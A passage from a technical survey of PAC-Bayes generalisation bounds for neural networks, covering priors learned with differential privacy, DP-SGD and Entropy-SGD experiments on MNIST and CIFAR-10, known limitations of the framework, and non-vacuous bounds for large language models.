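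Small errors can still have a large effect. If Q is a Gibbs posterior with prior N(w) and inverse temperature β₂, the average of ‖v − w‖/σ is at most √(2β₂B) + √(2/π). At β₂ = 30,000 and B = 4 this limit is 491, so d = 0.1 adds 49 nats and d = 1 adds 491. In a network with a million weights, an error of σ/1,000 in every weight already gives d = 1. The number of steps needed to get this close may grow exponentially with β, and nobody can measure the distance for a real network. The repair is therefore only partial, since it replaces exact sampling with an assumption we can't check.

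### The first test on MNIST

Dziugaite and Roy first ran the sampler on 50,000 MNIST images at β₁ = 1,000 and centred a Gaussian prior on the final weights. They then gradually raised the inverse temperature to a larger value β₂, while a penalty pulled the weights towards the prior's centre. This second stage aimed at the Gibbs posterior for the learned prior. With the log loss capped at 4, the first stage has ε = 0.16, which adds about 0.014 to the right side of the binary-kl bound. The table adds the resulting bounds to the earlier comparison with the Lever bound.

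| β₂ | Test error | Bound with private prior | Lever bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 12% | 21% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 7% | 35% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 6% | 65% | 100% |

The private-prior bound was informative for two networks where the Lever bound was not, because it keeps the actual KL divergence. Both bounds were vacuous at β₂ = 300,000.

However, the bound rises as the test error falls. At least part of the rise comes from overestimating the divergence. The calculation estimates Z from 100,000 random draws from the prior, which has the problem described earlier, and sets the posterior's training loss to zero in the formula for the divergence.

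The result was clearer on the synthetic data set, which had 50 examples with four input numbers each, using a network with 100 hidden units. The private bound still tracked the error at values of β where the same network overfits random labels and the Lever bound is vacuous. None of these numbers is a strict certificate, because the sampling was approximate.

### A sharper limit on max-information

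Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026), in *From Privacy to Generalization*, reduce the leading term of the max-information from nε²/2 to nε²/8. For exact ε-privacy, the proof comes down to Hoeffding's lemma:

1. Compare the joint distribution of S and W with the distribution they would have if they were independent. The log ratio of the two densities is a sum Λ₁ + … + Λₙ, where Λᵢ is the log of how much more likely xᵢ becomes once we know W and the earlier examples.
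2. By Bayes' rule and privacy, changing xᵢ while keeping W and the earlier examples fixed changes Λᵢ by at most ε. So Λᵢ lies in an interval of length ε. If m is its mean, Hoeffding's lemma gives E[exp(t(Λᵢ − m))] ≤ exp(t²ε²/8) for every t.
3. The average of exp(−Λᵢ) is exactly 1, because this factor turns the conditional distribution of xᵢ back into the original one. Putting t = −1 into the previous step therefore gives m ≤ ε²/8.
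4. For t > 0, it follows that E[exp(tΛᵢ)] ≤ exp(t(1 + t)ε²/8). Multiplying over the n examples and applying Markov's inequality, we find that the sum exceeds n(1 + t)ε²/8 + ln(1/b)/t with probability at most b.

The best t then gives

I_b ≤ nε²/8 + ε√( n ln(1/b) / 2 ).

At ε = 1, with the same n and δ as before, the limit drops from 30,363 to 7,833 nats and the lowest possible error bound from 39.7% to 12.3%.

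For a single Gibbs draw, substituting ε = 2β/n turns this limit into β²/(2n) + β√(2 ln(1/b)/n), which has the same form as the limit on the KL divergence in the Lever bound. Learning a private prior at β₁ therefore adds about as much to the bound as that KL limit does at β₁. Fitting the posterior further to the data adds only its actual divergence from the prior.

### Weaker forms of privacy

Practical private training rarely satisfies exact ε-privacy. Approximate privacy adds a small number ρ to the right side of the definition:

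Pr[ A(S) ∈ B ] ≤ exp(ε) Pr[ A(S′) ∈ B ] + ρ.

Here ρ is the parameter usually written δ. If b is greater than nρ, Lampert and colleagues prove nearly the same limit as for exact privacy, with b − nρ in place of b and an extra term proportional to nρ/(b − nρ). At n = 60,000, b = 0.025, ε = 0.03 and ρ = 10⁻⁸, the extra term is only 0.03 nats.

If b is less than nρ, approximate privacy puts no finite limit on the max-information. For example, an algorithm could publish one randomly chosen training example and its position with probability nρ, and otherwise output nothing. Any given example becomes public with probability only ρ, so the algorithm satisfies approximate privacy even with ε = 0. The published example always matches the sample it came from, but if there are M equally likely examples, it matches an unrelated sample with probability only 1/M. The max-information therefore grows with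 M, which can be arbitrarily large. For b = 0.025 and n = 60,000, a finite limit requires ρ to be below about 4 × 10⁻⁷.

Rényi privacy suits Gaussian noise better. It limits an average of the density ratio instead of its largest value. Let p and p′ be the output densities for S and S′. For some order r > 1, the condition is

(1/(r−1)) ln E_{w∼p′}[ (p(w)/p′(w))ʳ ] ≤ ε.

Gaussian noise satisfies it because the ratio is very large only where draws are very rare. The corresponding limit holds for every b between 0 and 1. With v = (n/8)(ε + ln(8/b)/(r−1))², it is

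I_b ≤ v + 2√( v ln(2/b) ) + ln(2/b)/(r−1).

For large r, v is close to the familiar nε²/8. When privacy is weak, the alternative limit n(ε + ln(1/b)/(r−1)) can be smaller.

### Priors from noisy gradient descent

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) is the usual way to train neural networks privately. At each step it computes one gradient per example in the batch and shortens any gradient longer than a threshold ζ. It then sums the gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation sζ to each coordinate, where s is the noise multiplier. The weights may follow any update rule, such as momentum or Adam, that uses the data only through these noisy sums.

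In the streaming version, DP-SGD makes one pass over T separate batches of m examples. Lampert and colleagues prove a bound for this case that uses the form of the noise directly, with a leading term from the Gaussian formula for the KL divergence. For two independent batches, the expected squared distance between the sums of clipped gradients is at most 2mζ². Dividing by 2s²ζ² gives m/s² nats per batch, or n/s² for the whole sample. In their MNIST experiment, with 60,000 images in twelve batches and s = 10, this is 600 nats. The full bound also covers unlucky draws, and for b = 0.00045 it is 1,381 nats.

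DP-SGD can also choose each batch at random, including every example independently with the same small probability (Poisson subsampling). This hides whether a particular example took part in a given step, which strengthens privacy and lets training make several passes over the data without losing too much of it. The streaming theorem does not cover this version, so the experiments use the Rényi limit.

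For the certificates, Lampert and colleagues centred a Gaussian prior on the weights from DP-SGD and then trained a Gaussian posterior by minimising the bound. They tried up to 100 settings of DP-SGD and ten prior widths, and paid for the choice with a union bound. Unlike the Langevin experiments, the max-information here applies to the training algorithm as they ran it. The table shows the results for an MNIST network with 1.2 million parameters, with a confidence of 95%:

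| Prior | Max-information | Training loss of posterior | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data | none | 0.104 | 0.325 |
| DP-SGD, streaming | 1,381 nats | 0.163 | 0.273 |
| DP-SGD, Poisson subsampling | 1,224 nats | 0.144 | 0.233 |

The posterior with the data-free prior fits the training set best but has the worst bound. Its total penalty is about 8,200 nats, compared with 1,500 for the best private prior. Of those 1,500 nats, 1,224 are max-information, so the posterior is only about 250 nats from its prior. The DP-SGD weights had a bound of 0.248 before any further training.

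On CIFAR-10, Lampert and colleagues trained three convolutional networks, using Poisson subsampling for the private priors:

| Layers | Parameters | Training loss, private prior | Bound, private prior | Bound, data-free prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9,946 | 0.534 | 0.716 | 0.738 |
| 9 | 5,851,338 | 0.629 | 0.782 | vacuous |
| 15 | 13,193,930 | 0.648 | 0.757 | vacuous |

They describe these as the first non-vacuous bounds for networks of this size, trained with an algorithm used in practice, that need neither compression nor a split sample.

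But the certified networks are poor classifiers. The largest one misclassifies about 65% of its training images, and its guarantee of at most 75.7% error is only modestly better than the 90% error of random guessing. It also has a higher training loss and bound than the network with fewer than 10,000 parameters. The split-sample bounds of Clerico and colleagues were far lower, at 16.0% for a 15-layer network on the same data.

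The noise helps to explain the difference, because DP-SGD adds it to every weight and the length of the noise vector therefore grows with the square root of the number of parameters. In the experiments, s was at least 10 and a batch held about 5,000 images. For the network with 13.2 million parameters, the noise vector is therefore at least seven times as long as the maximum length of the sum of gradients. For the smallest network, that maximum is five times the length of the noise vector at s = 10.

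The strong noise also rules out memorisation. Like the Lever bound, the theorem must hold for random labels, so an algorithm that can fit random labels from ten equally likely classes must have a max-information of at least about n ln 10, which is about 138,000 nats for 60,000 examples.

Lampert and colleagues aim for a bound that covers the whole learning process, including the training of the prior, rather than a guide for practitioners. Covering the whole process is an advantage over splitting the sample, but the bound explains generalisation only for training with strong noise. As the noise level s approaches zero, the leading term n/s² grows without limit, so the theorem gives no guarantee for ordinary SGD. Dividing this term by n leaves 1/s², so more data helps only if it allows more noise at the same accuracy.

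### Other forms of stability

Differential privacy is a strict form of stability, the property that replacing one example changes the result only a little. Rivasplata and colleagues use the stability of the Gibbs distribution directly, without max-information. With a Gibbs posterior G_γ as the prior, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

L(Q) − L̂(Q) ≤ ( KL(Q‖G_γ) + 2(1 + 2γ/√n) + ln((1 + √e)/δ) ) / √n.

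This holds for a posterior Q that comes from one rule fixed in advance. The prior is the entire Gibbs posterior, which the max-information argument did not cover. At n = 60,000, γ = 900 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap is 8.4 percentage points when Q equals the prior. Each nat of divergence from the prior adds 0.4 points because the denominator is √n instead of n, so the bound is useful only for posteriors very close to the prior.

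In separate work from 2018, Omar Rivasplata and others assumed only that training is stable, meaning that replacing one example moves the learned weights a short distance. They centred a distribution-dependent prior on the average of the learned weights over all possible samples. Stability keeps the learned weights close to that average with high probability, so the KL divergence is small even though nobody can compute the prior.

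## Entropy-SGD: training that optimises the free energy over the prior

Some training methods, such as Entropy-SGD, choose a prior using the whole sample, although they were not designed to. Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues (2016) proposed Entropy-SGD as a variant of SGD that searches for wide regions of low training loss. Dziugaite and Roy (2018) proved that it minimises a PAC-Bayes bound with respect to the centre of the prior.

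Chaudhari and colleagues trained a small convolutional network, with about 47,000 weights, on MNIST and measured the curvature of the loss at the final weights. It was below 10⁻⁴ in about 94% of directions, while the largest curvature was almost 40. They concluded that ordinary training tends to end in wide valleys, and looked for an objective that favours such valleys directly.

### The local-entropy objective

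For weights w, the local entropy is

F(w) = ln ∫ exp( −βL̂(w′) − (βγ/2)‖w′ − w‖² ) dw′.

The integral runs over all weight vectors w′. Each one contributes more if its training loss is low and if it is close to w, so F(w) is large when many weight vectors near w have low training loss. The parameter γ > 0, called the scope, sets how fast the contributions fall off with distance from w.

To find the gradient, differentiate the logarithm. The exponent's derivative with respect to w is βγ(w′ − w), so

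∇F(w) = βγ( ⟨w′⟩ − w ),

where ⟨w′⟩ is the average of w′ under the density proportional to the integrand. Raising F therefore means moving the weights towards this local average. If two equally deep valleys lie near w, the wider one contributes more to the average and attracts the weights more strongly.

The objective is also smoother than the training loss. For a single weight with L̂ = ½cw², the local average is γw/(c + γ), and the gradient of −F/β is

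( cγ/(c + γ) ) w

instead of cw. A flat direction keeps nearly its original curvature, while a steep one has its curvature capped at γ.

Nobody can compute the average exactly for a neural network, so Chaudhari and colleagues estimate it with an inner loop of Langevin sampling. One update works as follows:

1. Set w′ and a running average μ equal to the current weights w.
2. Repeat 5 to 20 times: draw a batch of examples, take the step w′ ← w′ − η′( ∇L̂(w′) + γ(w′ − w) ) + √(2η′/β) ξ with fresh Gaussian noise ξ, and replace μ by 0.25μ + 0.75w′.
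3. Update the weights: w ← w − η(w − μ).

At η = 1, the initial value in the paper's image experiments, the last step moves the weights to μ if momentum is not used. In most experiments, γ grew slightly after every update, so training explored large regions first and smaller ones later.

Entropy-SGD was about as accurate as standard methods. With it, a convolutional network had an error of 0.50% on MNIST, compared with 0.51% for the optimiser Adam, and another had an error of 7.81% on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.71% for SGD. A recurrent network trained on text did slightly better with Entropy-SGD than with SGD, after the equivalent of 25 passes over the data instead of 55.

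### Local entropy as a bound on the true risk

The theorem concerns Gaussian priors centred on the weights. Fix β and γ, and let P_w be the Gaussian with mean w and variance 1/(βγ) in every direction. For a bounded loss, the weights that maximise F(w) are exactly the ones that minimise the linear bound over the prior's centre, when Q is the best posterior for each prior. The proof needs three steps:

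1. The density of P_w at w′ is (βγ/2π)^(d/2) exp(−(βγ/2)‖w′ − w‖²), where d is the number of weights. The exponential also appears in the local entropy, so F(w) = ln Z_w + (d/2) ln(2π/(βγ)), with Z_w = E_{P_w}[exp(−βL̂)].
2. For each w, the best posterior is the Gibbs posterior G_w, and the bound then equals the free energy −(1/β) ln Z_w plus terms that do not depend on w.
3. By step 1, this free energy is −F(w)/β plus a constant. The largest local entropy therefore gives the smallest bound.

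The inner loop samples from G_w, so it approximates the best posterior for the current prior. For a fixed Q with mean m, KL(Q‖P_w) depends on w only through (βγ/2)‖m − w‖², so the best prior is centred at m. An outer step with η = 1 approximates this prior. If both steps were exact, the free energy would never rise. Statisticians call this alternation the expectation-maximisation algorithm.

The two parameters have separate roles, which the quadratic basin makes visible. With curvature cᵢ in direction i and the prior centred on the minimum, the free energy is

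L̂(w) + (1/(2β)) Σᵢ ln( 1 + cᵢ/γ ).

The scope γ acts as a threshold, since directions with curvature far below γ add almost nothing to the penalty. The inverse temperature β sets how large a drop in training loss offsets one nat of this penalty. Together, γ and β determine the width of the prior, which shrinks if either grows.

### Why the bound is invalid

Entropy-SGD fits the prior's centre to the training sample, which the PAC-Bayes theorem does not allow, so the free energy it minimises is no longer a valid bound on the true risk. The prior cannot concentrate on a single network that memorises the sample, because its shape and width are fixed, but this does little to prevent overfitting if the prior is very narrow.

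In practice the prior was extremely narrow because the experiments used much less sampling noise than the definition of local entropy requires. A Langevin step at inverse temperature β needs noise of size √(2/β) times √η′. Chaudhari and colleagues defined the local entropy with β = 1, which requires a factor of √2, but their experiments used 10⁻³ on MNIST and 10⁻⁴ on CIFAR-10. Dziugaite and Roy point out that this changes the distribution that the inner loop samples. The smaller factors correspond to β = 2 million on MNIST and 200 million on CIFAR-10.

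At such low temperatures, the objective hardly favours wide basins. Suppose γ = 1 and, in 1,000 directions, a sharp basin has a curvature of 100 and a flat basin has a curvature of 1. The flat basin's penalty is smaller by 500 (ln 101 − ln 2), or 1,961 nats. This offsets 0.098 of extra training loss at β = 20,000, but only 0.00001 at β = 200 million. Pittorino, Lucibello and colleagues (2020) note in *Entropic gradient descent algorithms and wide flat minima* that, with no noise, the method approximates a proximal step, which minimises the loss plus a penalty on distance from w. Any preference for wide basins would then have to come from the random batches.

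The linear bound would be useless at these temperatures even for a prior fixed in advance. With 60,000 examples, its last term β/(8n) is about 4 at β = 2 million.

Dziugaite and Roy tested the method on a two-class version of MNIST that separates the digits 0–4 from 5–9. With random labels, where the true error is 50%, Entropy-SGD overfitted at noise factors of 0.005 and below (β of at least 80,000). Available implementations quickly reached zero training error on random labels. So did the Gibbs posterior around the learned weights, so adding the noise that the theorem requires does not make the bound hold. At a noise factor of 0.01 (β = 20,000), Entropy-SGD did well on true labels and did not memorise random ones, though its test error was still worse than that of SGD.

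### The repair: noise in the outer loop

Dziugaite and Roy's solution, Entropy-SGLD, makes the prior's centre approximately private. It keeps the inner loop and adds Gaussian noise to each outer step:

w ← w + (η/2) ĝ + √(η/κ) ξ,

where ĝ is the estimate of ∇F(w) and κ is a second inverse temperature, for the outer loop. The aim is to draw w with a density proportional to exp(κF(w)), which is the exponential mechanism from the previous section applied to local entropy.

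Its privacy follows quickly. For a loss with range B, replacing one example changes βL̂(w′) by at most βB/n for every w′, so F(w) changes by at most the same amount. By the argument for a single Gibbs draw, one exact draw of w is ε-private with

ε = 2κβB/n.

In the MNIST experiments, Dziugaite and Roy capped the log loss at B = 4 and chose κ = 1 and β = √n, which is about 245 for 60,000 images. These choices give ε = 0.033 and an inner noise factor of 0.09, which is far larger than the original method's. They kept γ = 1 throughout, so the prior had a standard deviation of 0.064 in each weight.

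They trained a convolutional network with 126,711 parameters on both true and random labels, and two fully connected networks with 834,601 and 2,385,185 parameters on true labels. On true labels, the convolutional network had a test error of about 2%, both for the weights w and for the Gibbs posterior around them. Its generalisation gap was close to zero and its PAC-Bayes bound was roughly 3%. On random labels, it did not overfit even after thousands of passes over the data. The two fully connected networks had nearly identical errors and bounds, although one has almost three times as many parameters as the other.

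Almost all of the gap between the 2% training error and the 3% bound comes from the penalty for using a private prior. Dziugaite and Roy used an early form of the private-prior theorem, which adds 2ε² to the right side of the binary-kl bound. This term is only 0.002, but with the usual logarithmic term it raises a training error of 2% to a bound of 3.1%, even with zero divergence. The later form of the theorem would give just under 2.7% at δ = 0.05, also with zero divergence. The divergence is small because β is small and KL(G_w‖P_w) is at most β times the difference in training loss between the prior and the posterior.

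This protection reduces accuracy. Dziugaite and Roy report that Entropy-SGLD had 5 to 10 times the test error of ordinary SGD and learned much more slowly than Entropy-SGD. On the usual ten-class MNIST task, Entropy-SGLD's test error was 3–8%, and the bounds for the convolutional network were about three percentage points above that network's test error.

### Had the sampler converged?

All these bounds assume that the outer loop has reached its limiting distribution, which nobody can check for a real network. Dziugaite and Roy ran the sampler far beyond the point where training seemed to settle. They reported no overt evidence that the assumption was badly wrong, but described the bounds as optimistic.

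Sharper theorems now allow a stricter test of whether the sampler's output was close to a private draw in the CIFAR-10 experiments. In the best run, with κ = 0.004, β = 500,000 and γ = 3, the training error was about 6%, the test error about 19% and the bound about 32%. Here ε is 0.32, and the 2ε² term in the earlier theorem is enough to raise the bound from 6% to 32%, so the estimated divergence must have been very small. If we neglect it and take δ = 0.05, the later form of the private-prior theorem gives a bound of about 17%, and the max-information limit of Lampert and colleagues gives about 11%. Both are below the 19% test error. Since the theorems are proven, the most likely explanation is that the sampler's output was not close to a private draw.

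The outer update also has no penalty on large weights. Because the loss never exceeds 4, exp(κF(w)) stays above a positive constant however far w moves from zero, so its integral over all weights is infinite and no limiting distribution exists. A Gaussian base measure, which Dziugaite and Roy mention as an option, would fix this by adding weight decay.

Heller and Fetaya (2021), in *Can Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics Provide Differential Privacy for Deep Learning?*, show that a Langevin sampler stopped before it converges need not be private, even when an exact draw from the posterior is. In their example, a regression with a single weight and about 18 million data points, one exact draw satisfies approximate differential privacy with ε = 0.5. After 48 passes over the data, the sampler does not satisfy it even with ε = 38. Dziugaite and Roy's argument still holds, because it only needs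 the output to be near a private draw, but it depends on the sampler converging.

A more promising route does not require the sampler to converge. In *Differential privacy guarantees of Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms*, Bertazzi, Johnston and colleagues (2025) prove privacy guarantees, including Rényi privacy, for Langevin samplers with non-convex losses. When a user releases only the final state, the guarantee holds uniformly in the number of steps. It could be used in the PAC-Bayes bound through the Rényi limit on max-information, if the privacy is strong enough to keep the bound non-vacuous.

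### Later uses of local entropy

Most later work uses local entropy to train better networks and does not compute a bound. Pittorino and colleagues gave Entropy-SGD a new schedule for γ and compared it with SGD and with replicated SGD, which trains several copies of a network that attract one another. The two methods are closely related. For a whole number κ, the density exp(κF(w)) describes the centre of κ copies, each with its own training loss and a pull towards w. The table shows test errors in per cent after equal numbers of passes over the data:

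| Data and network | SGD | Entropy-SGD | Replicated SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 13.1 | 12.1 | 12.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-100, EfficientNet-B0 | 20.5 | 20.1 | 20.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 45.2 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 41.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 |

The final weights were also flatter, in the sense that random perturbations raised the training error less. But these runs used a noise factor of 10⁻⁴ and only five inner steps, so they give little evidence about the free energy at temperatures where the bound could be informative.

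*Entropy-MCMC* (Li and Zhang, 2023) removes the nested loops by sampling w and w′ jointly from the density proportional to exp(−βL̂(w′) − (βγ/2)‖w′ − w‖²), written here with β. The marginal density of w is then proportional to exp(F(w)), and the marginal distribution of w′ is the ordinary Gibbs distribution. Each step needs only one gradient of the training loss, as in standard Langevin sampling. Li and Zhang describe Entropy-SGLD as a theoretical tool, not a practical algorithm.

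Their identity gives another check on the MNIST experiments, where κ = 1. If both samplers had converged, then over repeated runs a network drawn from the Gibbs posterior around w would have the same distribution, and so the same average error, as one drawn by plain Langevin sampling at the same β. Dziugaite and Roy found errors about three percentage points higher with plain Langevin sampling at the same privacy level. Unless single runs vary that much, at least one sampler was still far from convergence.

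Bruno, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, object that Entropy-SGD doubles memory use because it stores extra copies of the weights. They instead evaluate each gradient at randomly perturbed weights. This minimises the training loss averaged over a Gaussian around w, which for small noise of variance σ² is about L̂(w) + (σ²/2) Σᵢ cᵢ. The penalty is linear in the curvatures cᵢ, so a few very steep directions affect it much more than they affect the logarithmic penalty of local entropy. In PAC-Bayes terms, the loss is averaged over a Gaussian posterior, while local entropy uses the Gibbs posterior, which gives more weight to perturbations that fit the data.

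Physicists have also used local entropy to interpret ordinary SGD. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), the uneven noise of SGD can be seen as a bias towards regions of high local entropy, even where the loss is not the lowest, but some kinds of label noise can reverse this bias.

Minimising the free energy over priors has a longer history in Bayesian statistics. With log loss and β = n, it is the same as choosing the prior with the highest marginal likelihood, which is a form of empirical Bayes. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) defends empirical Bayes for neural networks, where expert knowledge rarely suggests a prior over weights. It argues that deep ensembles, which combine several separately trained networks, already do this implicitly. Like Entropy-SGD, empirical Bayes learns the prior from the sample, so it gives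 no PAC-Bayes guarantee by itself.

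## Where the bounds fail or fall short

For some problems that are easy to learn, no prior, even one that depends on the data distribution, gives a useful PAC-Bayes bound. *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (Livni and Moran, 2020) proves this for thresholds on a line.

### A learnable problem without a useful bound

The inputs are whole numbers from 1 to N, labelled −1 up to an unknown threshold and +1 above it. Any threshold that fits the sample lies between the largest negative example and the smallest positive one. Its true risk can exceed 1/4 only if the sample misses a stretch of probability at least 1/4 on one side of the true threshold. With n examples, the chance of this is at most 2 × 0.75ⁿ, so 19 examples are enough for 99% confidence that the risk is at most 1/4, however large N is.

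Livni and Moran showed that the PAC-Bayes theorem cannot give such a guarantee. Take any learning algorithm, any sample size n and any number K. If N is large enough, there is a distribution, with labels set by a threshold, such that for every prior P

KL(Q‖P) > K  or  L(Q) > 1/4

with probability at least 1/16 over the sample.

Suppose, for example, that the inputs are uniform, the true threshold is in the middle, and the learner returns the largest negative example. This number varies across roughly N/n values from sample to sample, and the prior has to cover them all. With n = 19 and N = 2⁶⁴, even the best prior leaves an average divergence of about 42 nats. At δ = 0.05, the binary-kl bound is then 92%.

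The learner could instead round its answer to one of 100 grid points, which limits the divergence to ln 100, or 4.6 nats. But then it fails if all the data lie between two grid points. A learner that knew the input distribution could place the grid at its percentiles and keep both the error and the divergence small. No single distribution is therefore hard for every algorithm, and the proof has to construct one for each:

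1. **Find regular behaviour.** Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that must appear in any large enough structure, gives a large set of inputs on which the algorithm's answers depend almost entirely on the order and labels of the examples, not on their exact values. The hard distribution is uniform on this set, with the true threshold in the middle.
2. **Find a jump.** A successful learner answers +1 with probability near 0 for low inputs and near 1 for high ones. By step 1, this probability is almost constant between neighbouring examples. It must therefore jump by an amount of order 1/n at one of the examples.
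3. **Move that example.** Keep the other examples fixed and move this one around between its neighbours. The order stays the same, so the jump moves with the example.
4. **Compare Q with a fixed prior.** Enough independent draws from Q locate the jump with probability at least 1/2. Draws from a fixed prior rarely do so for most of the M possible positions. For at least a quarter of the positions, KL(Q‖P) is therefore at least of order ln M/(n² ln ln M), which grows without limit as N increases.

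*Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) proved a forerunner of Livni and Moran's result: any learner that always outputs a threshold consistent with the sample reveals information of order at least ln ln N about the sample. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) extended Livni and Moran's result to every class with infinite Littlestone dimension, that is, every class on which an adversary can force any online learner to make arbitrarily many mistakes.

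The theorem has limited practical force because the set in step 1 grows only like the logarithm of N taken n times over, which Livni and Moran call perhaps the biggest caveat. They show that the sample size must grow at least like log* N, the number of times one has to take the logarithm of N to get down to 1, but this is only 5 even for N = 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. For 64-bit inputs, a uniform prior over all thresholds has a penalty of 44 nats. With 1,000 examples and no training errors, the binary-kl bound is then 5.0%, which is looser than the 0.4% from the direct argument but far from vacuous.

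### Priors from a doubled sample

A different kind of prior removes the dependence on N. The examples are drawn in n pairs, and a coin toss for each pair decides which member goes into the training sample. The learner never sees the other member, called a ghost example. The prior may depend on all 2n examples, as long as swapping the members of a pair does not change it. Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021), in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, call such priors almost exchangeable, a term from earlier work by Audibert.

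A basic version of the bound follows from the same steps as the linear bound:

1. Fix the pairs. Only the coin tosses are now random, and the prior is independent of them.
2. For one predictor, the ghost loss minus the training loss on a pair is equally likely to be positive or negative, and it lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's lemma then limits the exponential average of β times the mean difference to exp(β²/(2n)).
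3. Exchange the averages over the coins and the prior, and change measure from P to Q.
4. Average over the ghost examples, which turns the ghost loss into the true risk, and apply Markov's inequality.

With E′ for the average over ghost samples, we get that with probability at least 1 − δ every Q satisfies

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + ( E′[KL(Q‖P)] + ln(1/δ) )/β + β/(2n).

In the threshold problem, one of the 2n points determines the learner's output, so a prior spread evenly over these points has a penalty of only about ln(2n). With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 14.6%. The uniform prior gave a tighter bound for 64-bit inputs, but this bound holds for any N.

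The method covers every class with finite VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way (d = 1 for thresholds). Grünwald and colleagues show that some learner with minimal training loss has a divergence of at most d ln(2n), which recovers the classical VC bounds. If k training examples determine the predictor, the extra penalty is k ln(2n). These limits hold for every sample, so using them doesn't require collecting ghost data.

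For a given learner, the best such prior averages its posteriors over all 2ⁿ outcomes of the coin tosses. The expected divergence is then the conditional mutual information between the coin tosses and the learned predictor, given the pairs. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2020) introduced this quantity. It never exceeds n ln 2, even for a network with fixed real-valued weights, whose ordinary divergence from a Gaussian prior is infinite. A network that memorises random labels reveals almost every coin toss, so its bound is correctly vacuous. Computing the best prior for a real network would take 2ⁿ training runs.

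Grünwald and colleagues also improve the rate when some labels are wrong at random. Their bound then shrinks on average like (ln n)/n for threshold classifiers, while standard bounds shrink like √(KL/n). But the constants are too large for certificates. In the version that holds with probability 0.95, one term alone exceeds 1 until n reaches about 270,000.

### Noisy copies and the network in use

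The standard certificate covers only a network that adds fresh noise to its weights for every prediction, but most users run one network with fixed weights. Bastian and colleagues give the example of medical diagnosis, where a patient needs a single, reproducible answer. The noisy and fixed networks can also differ in accuracy, as they did for the MNIST network of García-Pérez and colleagues.

Drawing the noise once and keeping the result gives a reproducible predictor, which the single-draw theorem covers. Paul Viallard and colleagues proved an alternative in 2024 whose penalty does not depend on which weights one happens to draw. It uses the Rényi divergence, which for two Gaussians with the same covariance is λ KL(Q‖P), where λ > 1 is a number chosen in advance. In binary-kl form, it reads

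n kl( L̂(h) ‖ L(h) ) ≤ λ KL(Q‖P) + ((2λ − 1)/(λ − 1)) ln(2/δ) + ln(2√n).

Moving from the average over draws to one noisy network loosens the bound only slightly. For the MNIST-sized example with a divergence of 3,000 nats, λ = 1.035 gives a total of 3,224 nats, compared with 3,009 for the average. If the network we draw has a training loss of 2%, its bound is 10.3% instead of 9.9%.

That network still contains the noise. Taking a vote over the whole posterior Q on each input removes it. When the vote is wrong, predictors with at least half of Q's weight are wrong, so the vote's true risk is at most 2L(Q). The factor of two would raise Clerico and colleagues' 16.0% certificate on CIFAR-10 to 32%, although voting usually reduces the actual error.

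A limit that can be sharper is four times the probability that two predictors drawn independently from Q are both wrong on the same example. If each predictor errs 20% of the time, this gives 16% instead of 40% when their mistakes are independent, but 80% when they all make the same mistakes. Bastian and colleagues avoid these indirect limits by learning a distribution over the voting weights and drawing one set of weights from it. They report guarantees that are much better than those from the indirect limits and competitive with those for randomised votes.

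Leroux and colleagues survey bounds that cover all the weights a training run visits. In these bounds, the prior is a distribution over sets of weights. The term that measures how much the visited set depends on the data is intractable for practical optimisers, so recent results replace it with stability assumptions.

The two remaining practical options for the noiseless weights of a deep network are to use a held-out test or to store the weights with finite precision so that a discrete prior can give them positive probability. Both options give a guarantee only on average over inputs. Simeone and Romano point out that generalisation bounds give no usable measure of uncertainty for an individual input.

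### Bounds for language models

Most bounds for large language models use the discrete option. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first non-vacuous such bounds in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They used the Solomonoff prior, which doesn't depend on data and gives a model a weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the model. Nobody can compute K, but the size of any compressed file of the model gives an upper limit on it, as in Wilson's recipe.

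They bound the next-word error rate and the log loss in bits per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. To cap the log loss, they mix the model's prediction with a uniform guess over the vocabulary of V tokens:

p(token) = (1 − α) p_model(token) + α/V.

The loss then lies in an interval of length Δ = log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α). For a model that compresses to C bits and m independent training units, the penalty is at most

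Δ √( ( C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ) ) / (2m) ).

In this first paper, Lotfi and colleagues treated whole documents as the units, because tokens within a document depend on one another. There are far fewer documents than tokens, so the models must compress to a very small size. They trained only a short vector, which a fixed random projection and low-rank matrices expand into changes to the random starting weights, so the compressed file needs only the vector and a random seed. This gave non-vacuous bounds for models with more than 800 million parameters, but the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text.

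*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) treats tokens, rather than documents, as the data points. Its proof uses Azuma's inequality, a version of Hoeffding's for sequences in which each term may depend on the earlier ones. The table illustrates the penalty formula with α = 0.1. A full bound also includes the training loss, and the papers tune α.

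| Model | Training units | Penalty, bits per token | Uniform guessing, bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters at 4 bits | 8 million documents | 85 | 15.6 |
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters at 4 bits | 9 billion tokens | 2.5 | 15.6 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion parameters at 2 bits | 1.2 trillion tokens | 3.6 | 15.0 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion parameters at 4 bits | 1.2 trillion tokens | 5.2 | 15.0 |

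With so many training tokens, rounding the weights after ordinary training compresses the model enough for a non-vacuous bound. Published bounds are non-vacuous for models up to LLaMA2-70B, which writes high-quality text. The chat versions of LLaMA had looser bounds on next-token prediction than the base models.

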